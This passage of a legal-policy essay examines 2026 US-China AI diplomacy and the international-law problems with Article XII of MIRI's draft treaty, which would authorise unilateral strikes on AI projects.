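The United States and China, the two governments most likely to consider such strikes, began formal talks on AI in 2026. They agreed in May to hold a dialogue (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026) and held the first round in September (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). After President Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

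The White House did not say what would count as an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) also quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened limits on advanced AI chip exports to China. The day after the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By 28 November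 neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

None of these announcements includes a promise not to attack the other side's AI projects. The incident channel could still help in the way the Chayeses' managerial theory suggests. If a Chinese training run collapsed, Beijing could ask Washington whether it was responsible before deciding to retaliate. A false denial through an official channel would also damage American credibility if exposed. Keeping humans involved in military decisions would also help law restrain attacks, because a lawyer can advise an official considering a cyberattack but cannot interrupt a system that launches one automatically.

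A more direct model is the 1988 agreement in which India and Pakistan promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Every January they exchange lists of the sites it covers. A similar agreement on data centres would give the United States and China a clearer rule than Article 2(4), especially if it also banned cyber sabotage. But each would have to tell the other where its most important AI projects are, and give up the threat that MAIM depends on.

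## A draft treaty that would authorise strikes on AI projects

A treaty between the United States and China could forbid attacks on AI projects, as India and Pakistan did for nuclear sites, or it could authorise them. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would authorise such attacks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. No government has adopted the draft. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* calls an early version a starting point and says that the institute's staff are not policy experts.

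Under the draft, the United States and China would stop racing to build superintelligence and lead a coalition against it. Members could not train a new model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations that make up a training run. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times as many. Inspectors would monitor every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. An Executive Council would govern by consensus, with only the United States and China as members at first. Article XII, "Protective Actions", covers the use of force.

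### What Article XII permits

Any member may act alone, without asking the council first, against another member, a state that never joined, or a private group. It may use measures such as cyber sabotage, seizing chips, and military attacks on AI hardware. A state that leaves the treaty must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and members may still target it afterwards.

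The attacker needs "credible evidence" that the target is developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or "imminently intends" to. The draft does not define credible evidence, and another article makes the case easier to prove by presuming that any unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, whatever its real purpose. Between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, so a company in a non-member state could trigger Article XII by training an ordinary commercial chatbot.

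The article takes Article 51 of the UN Charter as its legal basis and asserts that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions" because of the scale and speed of the threat. Most of these actions would be preventive rather than pre-emptive, because the draft requires only the development work, not an attack, to be imminent. If the fear is that an AI will escape control, there may be no planned attack.

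The best defence of this claim relies on Scher and colleagues' definition of superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A state could not wait for such a system to attack, and its builders' good intentions would be no protection. But that argument applies only to a project that would produce such a system. Scher and colleagues set the training limit below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous, so exceeding it would not show that disaster was near.

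The precedents cited for the draft treaty are also weak. Chapter VII of the UN Charter empowers the Security Council, not individual states. Stuxnet, the American bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in June 2025 show that states attack weapons programmes, but they don't show that such attacks are legal.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements usually leave such threats unstated. They wrote theirs down because they consider deterrence essential to the treaty and think it works better when everyone knows the consequences of cheating. Stating the power also let them limit it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that frightened states might attack anyway, and that the treaty would make war less likely by offering them inspections and a way to settle disputes.

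### Restraints and permissions

Most of the article's clauses restrain the attacker, but each has a gap:

| Restraint | Gap |
|---|---|
| Force is a last resort, after measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council | Does not apply in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations" |
| The attacker minimises harm to civilians | Only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements" |
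| The attacker publishes its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping | It may wait until "security permits" |
| The action may not be a pretext for conquest, regime change or wider military aims | No independent body checks the motive beforehand |
| The Executive Council reviews each action | The review comes afterwards, and the council needs consensus |

The exception for urgent cases could cover almost every strike. At half their rated speed, 10,000 H100 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 56 hours, which is too little time for sanctions to work.

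Under the consensus rule, the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. In 1946 the American negotiator Bernard Baruch proposed that no veto should protect a state that broke its promise not to develop atomic weapons. This draft, by contrast, gives a veto to the two states most likely to break the rules or enforce them. An earlier version, published online as MIRI's *Article XII*, required the council to report on each action to a conference of all the members, but the later text dropped that requirement.

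Other clauses make it easier to use force. Members agree not to treat "measured" Protective Actions as provocative or as aggression, and not to answer them with reprisals or sanctions. Article I also requires members to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" against AI development in non-member states. If that covers military action, the treaty might prohibit a member from closing its airspace to the attacker, as Spain did during the Iran war. Such refusals by allies were among the clearest effects of law in that war.

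These promises apply only if the action meets Article XII's requirements, so a member that doubted the evidence could say it was free to object.

### Whether a treaty can authorise force

A treaty binds only the states that join it, so a non-member cannot violate the draft's training limits. Koplow (2016), in *You're Gonna Need a Bigger Boat*, recalls how the American lawyer Quincy Wright applied this principle to the Cuban missile crisis. Wright thought a vote of the Organization of American States might justify force against Cuba, which was a member, but could not justify stopping Soviet ships, because the Soviet Union had never joined.

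The UN Charter also limits what the draft treaty's members can agree among themselves. When two treaties conflict, the later one normally prevails between states that have joined both, but under Article 103 the Charter's obligations override those in any other agreement, even later ones. Members therefore could not use the draft treaty's Article XII to release one another from the Charter's ban on force against outsiders.

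The ban on aggression is also widely regarded as a peremptory norm, which states cannot set aside by agreement. The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification and legal consequences of peremptory norms* (2022) list it as one. *Questioning the Peremptory Status of the Prohibition of the Use of Force* challenges that status for the wider ban on force, but acknowledges that an overwhelming majority of scholars accept it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is entirely void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when it is concluded. If Article XII created such a conflict, the inspections and training limits could therefore be void too.

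### Consent and the Security Council

The best defence of strikes on members is that the members consented. Force used with a state's consent does not violate Article 2(4), as Corn and Jensen note for the Lieber Institute. Koplow, a law professor at Georgetown, applies this reasoning to a future treaty abolishing nuclear weapons. Each state would agree in advance that the others could use force against it if it cheated. Koplow argues that such force would not really be "against" the state, because the state had requested it.

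A government that agreed to strikes by treaty may be succeeded by one that objects when a strike comes. Koplow thinks the earlier promise should still count, but calls the question "a close case". Louis Henkin disagreed. The United States had defended its 1989 invasion of Panama partly by citing the Panama Canal treaties, and Henkin wrote that a treaty authorising such an attack would be void.

State practice partly supports Koplow. The African Union's members have given it a right to intervene in their countries to stop war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity, and few governments have objected. Cyprus is a less reassuring precedent. In 1960 it accepted a treaty that let Britain, Greece and Turkey take action to restore its constitutional order. Turkey cited that treaty when it invaded in 1974, and its troops are still there.

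Koplow's argument would cover only part of Article XII. In his scheme, a new body without vetoes would authorise force, probably by a large majority, and only against states that had joined and could not withdraw their consent. The MIRI draft lets one state decide, applies to non-members as well, and allows members to leave. Consent might justify a strike on a current member, but it cannot justify one on a state that never joined, and it is doubtful whether it could justify one on a state that has left.

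A Security Council resolution could also authorise strikes on states outside the treaty. It would be easier to pass than usual because the United States and China would already agree, but they would still need seven other votes and no veto from Britain, France or Russia.

If the Security Council gave treaty members standing permission to strike, one of them could rely on it years later over the objections of the rest, as the United States and Britain relied on a 1990 resolution to invade Iraq in 2003. Any permanent member could also veto an attempt to cancel the permission. Requiring the Council to approve each strike separately would be safer but slower.

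### A strike on disputed intelligence

Suppose the treaty is in force without a Security Council resolution, and a medium-sized country that refused to join has bought 10,000 H100 chips. A defector tells the United States that a training run above the limit will start within days. Satellite images show the site is drawing more power. The country's government says the chips are for weather forecasting. The United States destroys the building overnight, and the strike also destroys most of the evidence of what the chips were for.

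The United States publishes its Protective Action Statement and sends the Security Council an Article 51 letter. It argues that a defector and satellite images provide credible evidence, that the treaty presumes such training to be aimed at superintelligence, and that there was no time for sanctions. It asks the other members to keep their promise not to retaliate.

The country replies that it never accepted the limit and that no general rule restricts what it may build, as the International Court of Justice held in the Nicaragua case. It can also quote Scher and colleagues' commentary to show that crossing the limit would not have been an emergency. The draft gives an accused member 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, but it gives a non-member no such right. The country would almost certainly be the victim of an armed attack, so it could fight back and ask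 for help. A treaty member that helped would have to argue that the American strike did not meet Article XII's conditions.

Few bodies could settle the dispute. The United States could block a finding in both the Executive Council and the Security Council. The draft bases its dispute procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which encourages members to use the International Court of Justice, but the draft does not send disputes to the court. The remaining option would be a non-binding vote in the General Assembly.

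If the chips really were for weather forecasting, neither Article XI nor Article XII would require the United States to pay for the damage. Such mistakes are a serious risk because, as Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, harmless AI is hard to distinguish from dangerous AI. If a smaller member had carried out the strike, Washington and Beijing could have agreed to condemn it, so the review would restrain weaker states more than the two strongest.

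### Limit or licence

The argument that Article XII would mainly limit strikes assumes that leaders would probably consider attacking a rival's project if they believed it could kill everyone, even if an attack were illegal. Under the treaty, inspections would make them less dependent on guesswork, and an agreed limit would let rivals know what might provoke an attack. An attacker would also have to state its aims, and Goodman's work on pretexts suggests that this could make a wider war harder to justify. Most importantly, members would have stopped their own race, so an attacker could credibly say that it was not protecting its own lead.

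The argument that the treaty would mainly license strikes is that the attacker judges the evidence and the urgency and, if it is one of the two leading states, can also block the review. The promise not to retaliate makes attacking less risky, and the legal language gives hesitant officers and allies a reason to co-operate, as Hurd's theory predicts. Scher and colleagues want the threat to be believable, so they designed the treaty to make it easier to justify. A government could also use the treaty's terms without joining it, calling a raid on a rival a "Protective Action" under Article 51 while training larger models itself. This would let governments express the threats behind MAIM in legal terms.

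The second argument is stronger for Article XII considered alone, and much stronger if governments adopt its language without the rest of the treaty. The whole treaty would probably make a strike by either the United States or China on the other less likely, but mainly because of its inspections and training limits. Those could exist without Article XII, although Scher and colleagues would answer that nobody would obey them without a threat of force. Strikes on weaker states outside the treaty would probably become easier. Koplow observes that other countries cannot realistically contemplate invading the United States, Russia or China, whatever a treaty allows.

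A different voting rule would change this balance. Koplow distinguishes "red light" systems, in which an action goes ahead unless a council stops it, from "green light" systems, in which it needs approval first. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a red light for surprise inspections, which three-quarters of its council can cancel. The nuclear test ban treaty uses a green light, requiring 30 votes out of 51. The MIRI draft requires the council's approval before a surprise inspection but not before an air strike. Requiring approval for both, from a wider council in which no state had a veto, would make Article XII a much stronger restraint. A strike on a non-member would still need the Security Council's permission or a valid claim of self-defence.
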